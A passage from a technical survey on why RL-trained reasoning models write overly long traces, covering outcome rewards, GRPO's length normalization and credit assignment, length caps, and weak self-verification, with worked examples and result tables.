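The bottom row of the table overstates both how often the changes occurred and how much harm they did. About 70% of them occurred in Rush Hour, where the model solved almost nothing with or without a change. Excluding Rush Hour lowers the overall rate from 6.3% to about 2.8%. Problem difficulty also explains part of the gap in accuracy. After adjustment for differences between MATH-500 problems, traces with a change were still less accurate, but by only 5 to 8 percentage points. In crosswords, the apparent benefit was small enough to be chance.

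Changes of approach did not clearly help even when the smallest model was unsure, as measured by how widely it spread its probability over possible next tokens. In the most uncertain fifth of its MATH-500 traces, those with a change of approach were 7 points less accurate than those without one, although after adjustment for the problem this difference could have been due to chance.

By contrast, accuracy rose when models attempted each problem a second time with an added cue such as "Wait, something is not right, we need to reconsider." The smallest model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, a gain of 8.41 percentage points across all attempts, whether the model was uncertain or not. The second run corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones. In a slightly larger sample, the gain was 15.4 points for the most uncertain fifth of attempts and 5.8 for the rest.

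The same kind of cue raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 6 points but lowered Llama 3.1-8B's by 4. Some of the improvement may have come from having a second attempt. But the contrast suggests that the small Qwen models could often make good use of a prompt to reconsider, and were poor at reconsidering at the right times without one.

### Why two training runs can seem to disagree

These results seem to conflict with those of Wei and colleagues, who saw checking words become more frequent as they trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO. Model size probably doesn't explain the difference, since *The Illusion of Insight* covered models from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

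One study counted checking words, and the other counted changes of approach. Writing "Wait, let me verify" and then repeating the same calculation adds to the first count but not the second. A model could therefore learn to re-check more often without changing its approach more often, so both findings could be true of a single training run.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the models in *The Illusion of Insight* rarely expressed doubt at all. When the authors counted only the signalling phrases, they found them in 1.2% of the smallest model's MATH-500 traces at the highest level of randomness. (The stricter test gave 2.2% at the same setting in another part of the paper, which is odd, since it should never find more than the looser one.)

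The training conditions probably matter more. Wei and colleagues allowed 28,000 tokens, while *The Illusion of Insight* told the model to be concise and limited mathematics responses to 750 tokens, which left little room to solve a problem twice. Its prompt also told the model to repeat its steps if it spotted an error, so any reconsidering may have been there before training began. Training also changed these models only modestly. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 4 points on MATH-500, far less than R1-Zero gained on AIME in a run about ten times as long.

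The stricter test also seems to miss many changes of approach in long traces. It found one in only two or three of 500 DeepSeek-R1 traces, even though that model's traces are known for frequent second-guessing. The program passed only the first 4,096 characters of each trace to GPT-4o, and a DeepSeek-R1 trace can be much longer. The finding that changes of approach don't increase with training is therefore best supported for small models that write short responses.

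### Less variety between rollouts, more paths within them

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's rollouts more alike, as one would expect if it strengthens existing habits. Matsutani and colleagues measured this effect by sampling 256 rollouts for each problem from three mathematics competitions, grouping those with similar wording, and counting the groups. In most cases, reinforcement learning sharply reduced the number of different wrong rollouts and also reduced the number of different correct ones, although it gave Llama-3.1-8B more kinds of correct rollout. Imitating a stronger model's traces added new kinds of correct rollout and left the wrong ones largely in place.

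Training can reduce the variety of rollouts while adding rejected paths to each one. Suppose that, before training, a model solves a counting problem directly in half of its rollouts, and in the other half counts the opposite cases and subtracts them from the total. It follows each method straight through, so there are two kinds of rollout and no rejected paths. After training, every rollout starts with subtraction, stops at "wait", and switches to direct counting. The rollouts are now all of one kind, and each contains a rejected attempt at subtraction.

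Reinforcement learning could plausibly teach a model to doubt its work and restart. A rollout that tries two methods has two chances to reach the right answer. If such rollouts succeed more often, training makes them more common, and the model comes to restart in much the same way every time.

Matsutani and colleagues found some evidence of this pattern. They split the responses into sentences, grouped those with similar meanings, and mapped which groups followed which. After reinforcement learning, a few groups accounted for much more of the reasoning, and the map contained more loops, which they interpret as backtracking and verification. But the map combines all 256 responses to a problem, so it can contain a loop even if no response turns back. For example, one response might go from A to B to C while another skips from A to C.

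## Why a reward for the final answer alone sets no limit on length

An outcome reward ignores length, so training can strengthen a habit of re-checking without penalizing it. Zhai and colleagues make the stronger claim that, under such a reward, the best a model can do is to reason without end, whatever its training algorithm or data. Their argument holds only for a model that can't tell when it has solved the problem, because a model that can tell gains nothing by continuing.

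### Three actions and a theorem

Zhai and colleagues reduce reasoning to a series of steps. At each step the model takes one of three actions:

- ADVANCE attempts real progress and succeeds with probability p, independently of earlier attempts.
- IDLE writes text that contributes nothing, such as a repeated check.
- STOP ends the trace and gives the answer.

The problem needs K successes. The reward is 1 if the model has at least K when it stops, and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far.

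By the theorem, no policy with a finite expected number of steps is optimal. The proof constructs a better policy from any such policy. The new policy copies the old one, except that whenever the old one would stop with fewer than K successes, the new one keeps attempting ADVANCE until it has K. Every attempt has the same chance of success, so the new policy eventually reaches K successes and earns the reward with probability 1. The old policy sometimes fails, because the chance that all of its M attempts fail is (1 − p)^M, which is above zero for any finite M. Its expected reward is therefore less than 1, so it can't be optimal.

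The last part of the proof treats the number of attempts as independent of their outcomes. That is correct if someone decides to flip a coin ten times and then counts the heads, but wrong if they flip until the third head, because the number of heads is then always three, however many flips it took.

The improved policy in the proof works in this second way, since it must track its number of successes. If the old policy stops immediately, the new one attempts ADVANCE until the K-th success and then stops. It always earns the reward and needs K/p attempts on average, which is six when p = 0.5 and K = 3. The expected length is finite and no policy can score above 1, so this policy is a counterexample to the theorem.

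### Indifference and preference

For a model that sees its successes, the reward doesn't depend on anything after the K-th one, so the reward allows overthinking but doesn't cause it. The model earns 1 whether it stops at once or after a hundred IDLE steps. If a GRPO group contains only rollouts like these, every advantage is zero, and training neither removes the idle steps nor adds more.

The conclusion holds again if the model has to choose the number of attempts without seeing which ones succeeded. It can't use the improved policy from the proof, but it can make a simpler change and try K more times before stopping. Whenever the original policy would have failed, the extra attempts all succeed with probability p^K, so the longer policy always does better. For p = 0.5 and K = 3, the chances are as follows.

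| Attempts before stopping | Chance of a correct answer | Gain from one more attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 18.8 points |
| 6 | 65.6% | 11.7 points |
| 10 | 94.5% | 2.2 points |
| 20 | 99.98% | 0.009 points |

The gains from a longer trace become tiny but never reach zero, so a longer trace always has a higher expected reward. A model that can tell when an attempt has succeeded is certain to be right after an average of six attempts. Without that ability, it is still wrong about a third of the time after six attempts and about one time in twenty after ten.

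Even in this case the reward favours more attempts but not more idling, because IDLE never changes the count. A check that might catch a mistake is closer to an ADVANCE, while the tenth repetition of the same sum is idle. The reward doesn't discourage that repetition, but the theorem gives no reason for it to happen.

The framework also assumes that a model can't lose progress, which rules out answer drift. If further steps can spoil a correct answer, a model that reasons blindly may do worse by continuing, and the best length may be finite.

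Zhai and colleagues extend their conclusion to distilled models because these copy a teacher trained with an outcome reward. But a model that imitates finite traces also learns to write the marker that ends them, so distillation can pass on a teacher's unnecessary steps without making the student's traces unlimited.

### How well models can tell that they have finished

Real models fall between the two extremes, since they can check their work but make mistakes in doing so. *The Halt Vector* (Jayabahu and Adeleke, 2026) tracked how much probability a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave to the first token of the correct answer. This probability settled after a median of about 1,650 tokens, but the same rollouts ran to a median of about 3,700, or 2.24 times as long. These figures exclude the 13% of rollouts in which the probability did not settle within the 16,000-token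 limit.

The measure probably overstates how much the model knew. On easy problems, the probability was often high before any answer had appeared in the trace, partly because the model could guess how the answer would begin. The measure also requires the answer key, so it doesn't show that the model knew it was right.

In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that a model can detect when to stop reasoning, without using an answer key. Their search method kept several partial traces and continued those to which the model gave the highest average probability per token. On 100 MATH-500 problems, ordinary random sampling from a distilled 7-billion-parameter model gave 84% accuracy with responses averaging 3,419 tokens. The search with four partial traces gave 92% accuracy, and the responses it returned averaged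 2,609 tokens. When the end-of-trace marker came up as a possible continuation, the traces that used it usually ranked first.

Some of that improvement may come from the search, which considers many continuations the user never sees. But the result suggests that the model often rates a short, complete trace highly yet fails to produce it when choosing one token at a time. An outcome reward does little to correct this, because it gives the model no incentive to use the information it has about its own progress.

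### What a cost per step changes

Zhai and colleagues also define an objective with a length penalty, which is the expected reward minus λ times the expected number of steps. With any λ above zero, idle steps lower the score. If the penalty is 0.01 per step and STOP is free, a model that can observe its successes scores 1 − 6 × 0.01 = 0.94 on average in the example, and ten idle steps would lower that to 0.84. Its best policy is to stop at the K-th success, unless the penalty per step exceeds p/K, here one sixth, in which case it does better not to attempt the problem.

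A model that can't detect when an attempt has succeeded should make another only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than the penalty per attempt. With a penalty of 0.01, it should stop after 12 attempts, with a 98.1% chance of being right, because a thirteenth would add only 0.8 percentage points. With a penalty of 0.1 it should stop after 7, with a 77.3% chance, and with 0.001 after 16, with a 99.8% chance. The penalty makes the best length finite, but this model still has to accept some errors or make more attempts than it needs.

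*OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri et al., 2026) applied the same kind of objective to real traces, with a penalty λ for each token. If λ is 0.00001, 1,000 more tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by at least one percentage point. At the end of each paragraph of a trace, a small add-on to the model decides whether to stop. Ideally, it compares the chance that the current answer is right with the value of continuing, which is the expected later accuracy minus the penalty for the additional tokens.

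The best policy differs from stopping at a fixed level of confidence. Two partial traces may each have a 10% chance of giving the right answer if stopped now, yet one may be a line away from the solution while the other will never reach it. The best policy continues the first and stops the second, whereas a confidence threshold would continue both or stop both.

With one distilled 7-billion-parameter model, the add-on cut average trace length by 59% on GSM8K but by 7% on AIME problems. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on each. A per-token penalty can therefore shorten traces a lot on easy problems and leave most of the reasoning on hard ones. These results don't show whether a length penalty during training works as well, since the model then has to learn to solve the problem and to stop at the same time.

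### What limits length in practice

If the reward doesn't penalize length, the hard limits on a response are the context window, which is the amount of text a model can handle at once, and any lower cap that developers set during training. A cap indirectly penalizes long responses. *Learning When to Stop* (2025), in describing a method called ThinkPrune, explains that a response cut off at the limit usually contains no final answer and so earns no reward.

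But the penalty applies only at the cap. A rollout that finishes one token below it gets the same reward as one that uses a tenth of the allowance. In the three-action framework, a model that can't detect its successes should use the entire allowance on every problem.

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a token limit affects response length. The researchers trained a trillion-parameter model with rewards for correct answers and the right format. They limited each response to about 4,000 tokens at first, then doubled the limit every 800 steps until it reached 64,000. Responses grew steadily longer. In a separate test on a 104-billion-parameter model, raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens made responses much longer but barely increased the reward.

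The training update also contributed to this growth, alongside the reward. Tang and colleagues at first used a version that gives longer responses more weight, then switched to one that doesn't so they could control length. The finished model averaged 2,353 tokens in a mode trained with a limit of 4,000, and 8,085 in one with a limit of 16,000. A model that couldn't track its progress would have no reason to stop that early, although one that couldn't predict its exact length might leave a margin to avoid being cut off.

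### Outcome rewards can also shorten responses

Outcome rewards do not always favour longer reasoning, and in several training runs responses became shorter. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, wrote shorter and shorter responses when trained on one set of problems. When the researchers added a set of harder mathematics problems, its responses grew longer. According to the paper, length rises when longer responses are more likely to be correct, and falls when shorter ones are.

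In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with plain GRPO to answer questions about audio ended up writing almost no reasoning. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) describes a similar result for a model trained to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. With a reward for the answer alone, responses quickly became shorter. With an added reward for format, they stayed about as long as before training, and nearly all contained computer code that the model didn't work through. Both versions reached similar accuracy, so the extra text apparently didn't help, and rewarding correct answers didn't remove it.

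Length can also level off. In *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?*, Gan, Hao and Liu (2025) trained models on GSM8K and on the five difficulty levels of a larger set of competition problems. Reasoning length settled at a finite value, which was higher for harder problems and lower for larger models of the same family. Gan et al. attribute this to a balance between reasoning too briefly to solve the problem and reasoning so long that the model fits quirks of the particular question. A simpler cause may also contribute. Once nearly every rollout in a group is correct, the advantages shrink towards zero and the model stops changing.

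Gan and colleagues found that five training algorithms led to similar final lengths, and concluded that the algorithm doesn't matter. Tang and colleagues compared four algorithms on their 104-billion-parameter model and saw clear differences in how fast responses grew; one produced little growth. The algorithm may affect how fast responses grow more than their final length, but if a run stops early or hits a cap, the speed of growth also determines how long the responses are.

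These results fit a reward that doesn't depend on length better than one that always encourages longer responses. Training moves the model towards whichever lengths succeed more often. Where length makes no difference to success, it depends on the model's existing tendencies and the details of the update.

### Hard problems as a rival explanation

Some traces are long because the problem is hard. If a problem needs K = 3 successful steps and each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1, it takes 30 attempts on average, even for a model that stops at the right moment. Zhai and colleagues define redundancy as 1 − K/N, where N is the number of steps, so a 30-step solution counts as 90% redundant. But the model couldn't have known in advance that 27 of those attempts would fail. Caldarella and colleagues measure difficulty by the shortest reasoning that is enough for a given model to answer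 correctly. By that measure, dead ends before that point are part of the difficulty, and only the reasoning after it can be surplus.

Some problems do require reasoning that grows with their size. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on tasks that, according to the paper's theory, need a number of tokens at least proportional to the length of the input. One of these, the majority task, was to decide whether zeros or ones are more common in a list. Without reasoning, accuracy quickly fell to chance as the lists grew. With reasoning, it was nearly perfect, and token use grew in proportion to the list's length. On easier tasks, such as finding the largest number, GPT-5.2 did well without reasoning and didn't use more tokens for longer lists. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the majority task for a list of 101 items, or roughly 80 to 90 tokens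 per item, which is far more than counting requires.

Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, say that hard problems inevitably lead to slow reasoning. They started models from tens of thousands of slightly different internal states and counted the steps until the answer stopped changing. On hard puzzles, tiny differences in the starting state led to very different solving times. The slow runs stalled near saddle points, states that draw a process in from some directions and let it escape in others. These states corresponded to nearly correct solutions, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit or a dead end in a maze.

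Results from a small model trained on systems of equations suggest why this happens. Early in training, the model moved smoothly to the nearest solution, which was usually wrong. When it began to solve the systems correctly, wrong solutions still delayed it, but it no longer got stuck at them permanently. The model started taking these detours at the same time as it became able to leave a wrong answer.

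These are recurrent models, which repeatedly update an internal state and can convert it into an answer after each pass, without writing out their reasoning. The only language model among the main examples had 140 million parameters and was adapted to play Countdown. A model that writes text usually samples each token, and later tokens depend on everything it has already written, including any doubts expressed there. Something similar may happen in written traces, but the experiments don't test it. The experiments also measure the time until the answer settles, so they could at most explain long searches before an answer, not repeated checks after it.

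Difficulty also does not explain why some models use far more tokens than others on the same problems. In the puzzles studied in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), harder instances led to longer reasoning, but Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, consistently used the most tokens, while GPT-5 was the most accurate at every level of difficulty and used tokens most efficiently. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that the length of a trace correlated with the difficulty of a maze only when the maze resembled those in the training data.

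The value of extra length depends on the problem. When Tang and colleagues switched their finished model from its medium to its high reasoning mode, its average output rose from about 8,100 to 20,800 tokens. Accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose by only 0.6 percentage points, from 90.8% to 91.4%. On the February 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, it rose by 5.9 points from 80.4%.

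## How the training update reinforces unneeded steps

If the reward ignores length, the length of traces still depends partly on the update, the calculation that turns rewards into changes to the model. In GRPO, every token of a rollout gets the same advantage, so a pointless check in a successful rollout gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. The standard version also divides each rollout's contribution by its length, which weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. Both features can encourage unneeded text, although dividing by length favours stopping once a trace has reached the right answer.

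### Equal credit for every token

Suppose a correct trace has 3,000 tokens. The right answer appears at token 1,000, and the rest is re-checking that changes nothing. If the trace has an advantage of +1, the update raises the probability of all 3,000 tokens, including the 2,000 after the answer.

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes the whole response a single decision. Reinforcement learning was designed for series of decisions, where part of the task is to work out which ones mattered, and GRPO skips that part. The paper shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, GRPO comes close to a form of supervised fine-tuning on the model's own output, one that raises the probability of correct responses and lowers that of incorrect ones. Qwen3-8B reached 91.5% on GSM8K with this fine-tuning and 92.1% with GRPO.

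Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, can assign credit more finely than GRPO. It usually trains a second model, called a value model, to estimate the expected reward from each point in a response. Suppose the estimated chance of success is 50% before the key step and 100% after it. The key step then gets credit for the increase, and the later checks get almost none because they can't raise the chance further. GRPO omits the value model because training one takes a lot of compute. This seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, at least on easy problems. PPO brought Qwen3-8B to 91.8% on GSM8K, about the same as GRPO.

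Even a perfect value model would only reduce the credit for a harmless, useless check to zero, without penalising it.

### When the extra credit cancels out

Reinforcing a useless check in one rollout doesn't necessarily make such checks more common, because rollouts that stop at the same point get credit too. Suppose ten rollouts have the same first 1,000 tokens, ending on the right answer. The model has a 60% chance of writing "Wait" next and a 40% chance of ending the trace. Six rollouts go on, four stop, and all ten end with the right answer and an advantage of +1. (Their group also has to include some failures, or every advantage would be zero.)

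The six rollouts that continue make "Wait" more probable, and the four that stop make it less probable. Each push is proportional to one minus the probability of the choice, so an unlikely choice gets a larger push than a likely one. The pushes add up to 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 towards continuing and 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 towards stopping. If we ignore division by length and the limits on how far each probability can move, these cancel and the probability of "Wait" stays the same.

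Suppose instead that the first 1,000 tokens end on a doubtful answer, and checking improves the result. Rollouts that stop there are right 60% of the time, and rollouts that check are right 80% of the time. With advantages of +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, the average advantage is 0.2 for stopping and 0.6 for checking. The totals are now 4 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48 for stopping and 6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.44 for checking, so training makes "Wait" more likely.

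Unless a model can distinguish these two situations, it is likely to check its answer in both instead of learning to check only the doubtful one, because the same parameters produce the "Wait" in each case.

A habit that doesn't affect the reward can also spread or fade by chance. A group usually contains 8 or 16 rollouts, so the choices in it seldom match the model's probabilities exactly.

### Evidence from a training run

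Wei and colleagues examined whether GRPO training reinforced re-checking in Qwen3-4B-Base. Their run rewarded only correct answers and the right format. They split each trace into sentences, and after each sentence a program extracted a candidate answer and the verifier tested it. They defined answer emergence as the first sentence after which the candidate answer passed, and counted checking-related words before and after that point.

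Both counts rose during training, as did accuracy on the 2024 AIME. The researchers interpret the higher count before the answer emerges as a sign of more useful checking, and the higher count afterward as a sign of more overthinking.

The researchers also compared successful and failed rollouts for the same problem. Failed rollouts may never contain the right answer, so the researchers counted how often each rollout repeated its own final answer after first stating it, rather than measuring from the point where the right answer first appears. Successful rollouts repeated their answers more often. The gap was slight at the start of training, but Wei and colleagues argue that it was enough to start a feedback loop. In their account, GRPO reinforces the extra re-checking in successful rollouts along with the solution, and the next batch of rollouts contains more of it.

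The update may be reinforcing an existing habit, as the tests on other base models suggest. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found the habit in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero. When asked a question about Pascal's triangle, the model wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

### Weaknesses in the evidence

A count of checking words can rise because responses get longer. A sentence with the word "verify" may also introduce a useful test, and Wei and colleagues don't assume that everything after answer emergence is redundant. The sample also changes during training. Words after answer emergence can be counted only in rollouts that contain the right answer, and as the model improves, it produces such rollouts on harder problems, where it may have better reasons to check.

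Counting repeated answers also misses re-checking of any answer the trace later replaces. Without its last paragraph, the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5 has a final answer of 47, which it repeats twice after first stating it. With that paragraph, the final answer is 41, which it repeats only once. The full trace contains more re-checking but scores lower, because the repetitions of 47 no longer count. Rollouts that switch to a wrong answer will tend to score low for this reason, which could create some of the gap between successes and failures.

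Comparing rollouts for the same problem controls for problem difficulty, but not for differences in how each rollout began. A rollout that finds a clean solution early is likely to succeed and has plenty of tokens left to repeat its answer, while another may search for 20,000 tokens, guess, and stop. The repetition is then a consequence of success, and reinforcing it would largely cancel out, as in the first example above. The loop would work as described only if continuing from a given point led to more right answers than stopping there. That might be true early in training, when a weak model makes many mistakes that checking can catch.

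Wei and colleagues analyze a simplified version of the update, without the limits on probability changes. They claim that text after the answer can share the credit when it tends to occur in successful rollouts, but say that it isn't always reinforced.

Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its base model the same mathematics problems. R1-Zero reflected on its work more often, but its responses with reflection were not necessarily more accurate than those without it.

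The loop also doesn't seem to continue indefinitely. Wei and colleagues trained three finished Qwen3 reasoning models for another 100 steps with ordinary GRPO, and the models' traces became slightly shorter on average across a mix of mathematics, science and programming problems.

| Model | Average trace before, in tokens | Average trace after, in tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
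| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 17,407 | 16,739 | 71.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13,609 | 13,365 | 63.6% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 14,572 | 13,238 | 80.8% | 78.7% |

One likely reason is the 28,000-token limit during this training, which discourages very long traces. In the final tests, two of the models could write up to 81,920 tokens on most of the problems. The models' original training may also have already made their reasoning about as long as was useful. Either way, the growth that Wei and colleagues saw in a base model may not continue in a finished one.

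### Reasoning that has outlived its use

Training can also preserve reasoning that was once useful. Suppose a model learns to decide loan applications under a hidden rule that favours Canadians. In its early successes it may happen to discuss the applicant's income at length before approving the loan, and training reinforces the discussion together with the decision. Later the model may learn to apply the rule without written reasoning. Rollouts with the discussion then earn the same reward as rollouts without it, so the discussion can remain.

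Unneeded steps that remain in a model's reasoning are known as vestigial reasoning, by analogy with organs that remain after evolution has made them useless. According to an argument put forward in 2025, reinforcement learning favours whatever accompanied reward in the sampled rollouts, whether or not it contributed to the result. A step may also have been necessary when the model first learned to solve a type of problem, then become unnecessary as the model improved.

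Datta and colleagues forced models to answer multiple-choice questions before any reasoning, and the answers are consistent with much of the reasoning on these questions being vestigial. But they tested finished models. To show that the reasoning was vestigial, they would also need evidence that the model had needed it earlier in training.

The argument better explains why unneeded text persists than why it increases. If a habit doesn't affect the reward, training strengthens it as much as it weakens it on average, as in the first example with ten rollouts. A steady increase must have another cause, such as checks that help on some problems or a flaw in the update that favours longer text.

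These explanations are mostly qualitative, and several of them can fit the same increase in re-checking. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, is mainly interested in misaligned traits, but re-checking is also a trait whose frequency changes during training. Such a measurement could help show whether re-checking spreads because it improves answers or merely because it occurs in rollouts that succeed for other reasons.

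### Dividing by length

The other feature of the update is easier to analyse because it appears directly in the formula. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens of each rollout before it averages over the rollouts. For a rollout of L tokens with advantage A, each token therefore has a weight of

A / L

The total weight of a rollout is its advantage, A, regardless of length. Liu and colleagues pointed out that this weighting treats long and short responses differently. The table shows four rollouts from one group, two right and two wrong, so the advantages are +1 and −1. In the last column, a constant of 10,000 replaces each rollout's length.

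| Rollout | Length in tokens | Weight per token, divided by own length | Weight per token, divided by a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,000 | +0.001 | +0.0001 |
| Right | 10,000 | +0.0001 | +0.0001 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.001 | −0.0001 |
| Wrong | 10,000 | −0.0001 | −0.0001 |

When the training update divides each answer's reward or penalty by the answer's length, a wrong answer that is ten times longer than another gets a tenth of the penalty per token. Training therefore discourages short wrong answers more strongly than long ones, and the model's wrong answers tend to get longer. Among right answers, training favors the short ones, because an answer a tenth as long gets ten times as much credit per token.

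The earlier example with ten rollouts shows how this affects the decision to stop. All ten have the right answer at token 1,000. Four stop there, and six continue to token 3,000 without changing the answer. The credit per token in the longer rollouts is now a third of the credit in the shorter ones. The push for continuing falls from 2.4 to 0.8, while the push for stopping remains 2.4, so training makes the model more likely to stop. If all ten rollouts have the same wrong answer, the signs reverse and training makes the model more likely to continue.

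Dividing by length therefore discourages re-checking after a right answer, the form of overthinking that Wei and colleagues studied. It also encourages long, fruitless reasoning in rollouts that will fail. Whether a rollout will succeed is uncertain while the model is generating it, so a tendency to keep reasoning that the model learns from failed rollouts may also appear in successful ones.

Samineni and colleagues attribute longer responses to the equal division of credit among tokens. This explanation combines two separate features, giving every token in a rollout equal credit and dividing that credit by the rollout's length. In the last column of the table, tokens in a rollout still get equal credit, but the amount no longer depends on length. The bias comes from dividing by length, and developers can remove it without working out which steps deserved credit.

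### Why the failure rate matters

The bias shortens right answers and lengthens wrong ones, so its effect on average length should depend on how often the model fails. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* states that high accuracy leads to shorter responses and low accuracy to longer ones.

The rule is easiest to see in an update that gives every right rollout a weight of +1 and every wrong one a weight of −1. If six of eight rollouts are right, a total weight of 6 favors shorter right answers and a total weight of 2 favors longer wrong ones. If only two are right, the totals are reversed. Samineni and colleagues compared GRPO with a fine-tuning method that gives right and wrong responses weights of equal size, as in this example.

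GRPO's advantages offset much of this difference. If six of eight rollouts are right, the group mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right rollout gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. The two wrong rollouts therefore have the same total weight as the six right ones, about 3.46. This balance holds for any mix of right and wrong rollouts because the advantages in a group always add up to zero.

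For this reason, the length bias in GRPO is fairly small, according to the paper. The average length can still change when the totals are equal, because right and wrong rollouts contain different text and usually differ in length. But a high failure rate alone explains growing responses under GRPO less well than the simple rule suggests. The failure rate matters more when another part of the algorithm gives more weight to either the right or the wrong rollouts.

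Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), for example, compares the old and new probabilities of the whole response, whereas GRPO compares them for each token. If the change falls outside the permitted range, GSPO can drop the entire response from the update instead of a few of its tokens. Developers often set the range so that probabilities can rise further than they can fall, and *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* reports that this setting removes more wrong responses than right ones. The right responses then dominate the update, and the division by length favours short ones.

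The paper compares Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with GRPO and with GSPO, keeping everything else the same, including the reward and the problems. Responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO, so the update alone could determine whether they grew or shrank.

### The same bias in PPO software

PPO's original formula sums the contributions of a response's tokens without dividing by its length. But all five open-source PPO programs for training language models that Liu and colleagues examined did divide by length. The practice began before GRPO was published.

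Liu and colleagues suspect that dividing by response length is a habit carried over from pretraining. In pretraining, developers pack text into blocks of a fixed length, so the divisor is constant, which makes the calculation more stable and treats all blocks equally. In reinforcement learning, responses vary in length, so the same division introduces a bias.

Two of the five programs came from projects that reproduced R1-Zero's training with PPO instead of GRPO and also saw responses grow. Their software contained the same division, so their results don't rule out the bias as a cause of the growth. Samineni and colleagues also cite a 2025 theoretical analysis by Mehdi Fatemi and colleagues, which traces longer responses to the optimisation process itself.

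### Whether responses still grow without the bias

Liu and colleagues designed Dr. GRPO to remove the distortions caused by two divisions in GRPO. It leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and it divides by a constant instead of by each response's length. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, using only an outcome reward.

Responses grew longer under both algorithms while the reward was rising. They kept growing under GRPO after the reward's rise slowed, whereas Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five sets of test problems, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was similar. Liu and colleagues found a similar difference in length with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that they had trained on extra mathematics text before reinforcement learning.

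Responses can therefore grow longer during training for more than one reason. Some of the growth occurs without the bias and may reflect reasoning that helps the model solve more problems. Growth that continues after the reward has levelled off is more suspicious. The bias may also have helped lengthen R1-Zero's responses, although the experiments with small models don't show by how much.

Liu and colleagues conclude that Dr. GRPO reduces overthinking. Their clearest evidence is that wrong answers became shorter, which saves tokens but doesn't show that the model stopped sooner after finding a right answer. Removing the division by response length also removes the extra credit for short right answers, so re-checking could in principle become more common in successful rollouts. And because Dr. GRPO makes two changes at once, the comparison doesn't show that the length change caused the whole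 difference.

Samineni and colleagues tested the role of failures in another way. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the number game Countdown with GRPO and with two versions of fine-tuning on the model's own responses. One version used both right and wrong responses, and the other only right ones.

| Training method | Final accuracy | Length of right answers | Length of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
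| GRPO | 71.4% | Rose slightly | Fell, then rose substantially |
| Fine-tuning on right and wrong responses | 65.9% | Rose slightly | Fell, then rose substantially |
| Fine-tuning on right responses only | 53.6% | Stayed about the same | Stayed close to that of right answers |

The pattern fits the bias, since wrong answers grew much longer only when the model trained on its failures. But leaving out the failures also removes everything else the model could learn from them, including which approaches don't work. The model trained only on correct responses also solved fewer puzzles, so its failures would have included some easier ones, while the more accurate models failed mainly on harder puzzles, where long attempts are expected. Liu and colleagues' comparison is better evidence about the division itself, because both of their algorithms used the failures.

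Removing the bias from GSPO made responses longer instead of shorter. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* introduces LUSPO, which multiplies each response's contribution by its length to cancel GSPO's division by length. LUSPO's responses were at least 1.5 times as long as GSPO's, and accuracy improved.

| Model | Algorithm | Average response, in tokens | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | Accuracy, AIME 2025 |
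|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6% | 76.3% |

These models grew more accurate as they wrote more, even though the reward included a small penalty for responses close to the token limit. At least some of the reasoning that GSPO had suppressed was probably useful. The paper treats longer responses as a sign of greater ability, but average length doesn't show how much of the added text came after the right answer.

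## How weak self-verification leads models to reject good paths

Training may make a model check its answers more often without making the checks better. Once deployed, the model relies on these checks to judge its own answers. If it rejects a right answer, it drops a good path and keeps searching, which makes the trace longer. It can also accept a wrong answer, in which case the trace ends too soon and the user gets a mistake.

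A model with weak self-verification can reject right answers or accept wrong ones. Only the first error looks like overthinking, but trying to avoid the second can cause it, because each extra check for wrong answers is another chance to reject a right one.

### An illustration with invented numbers

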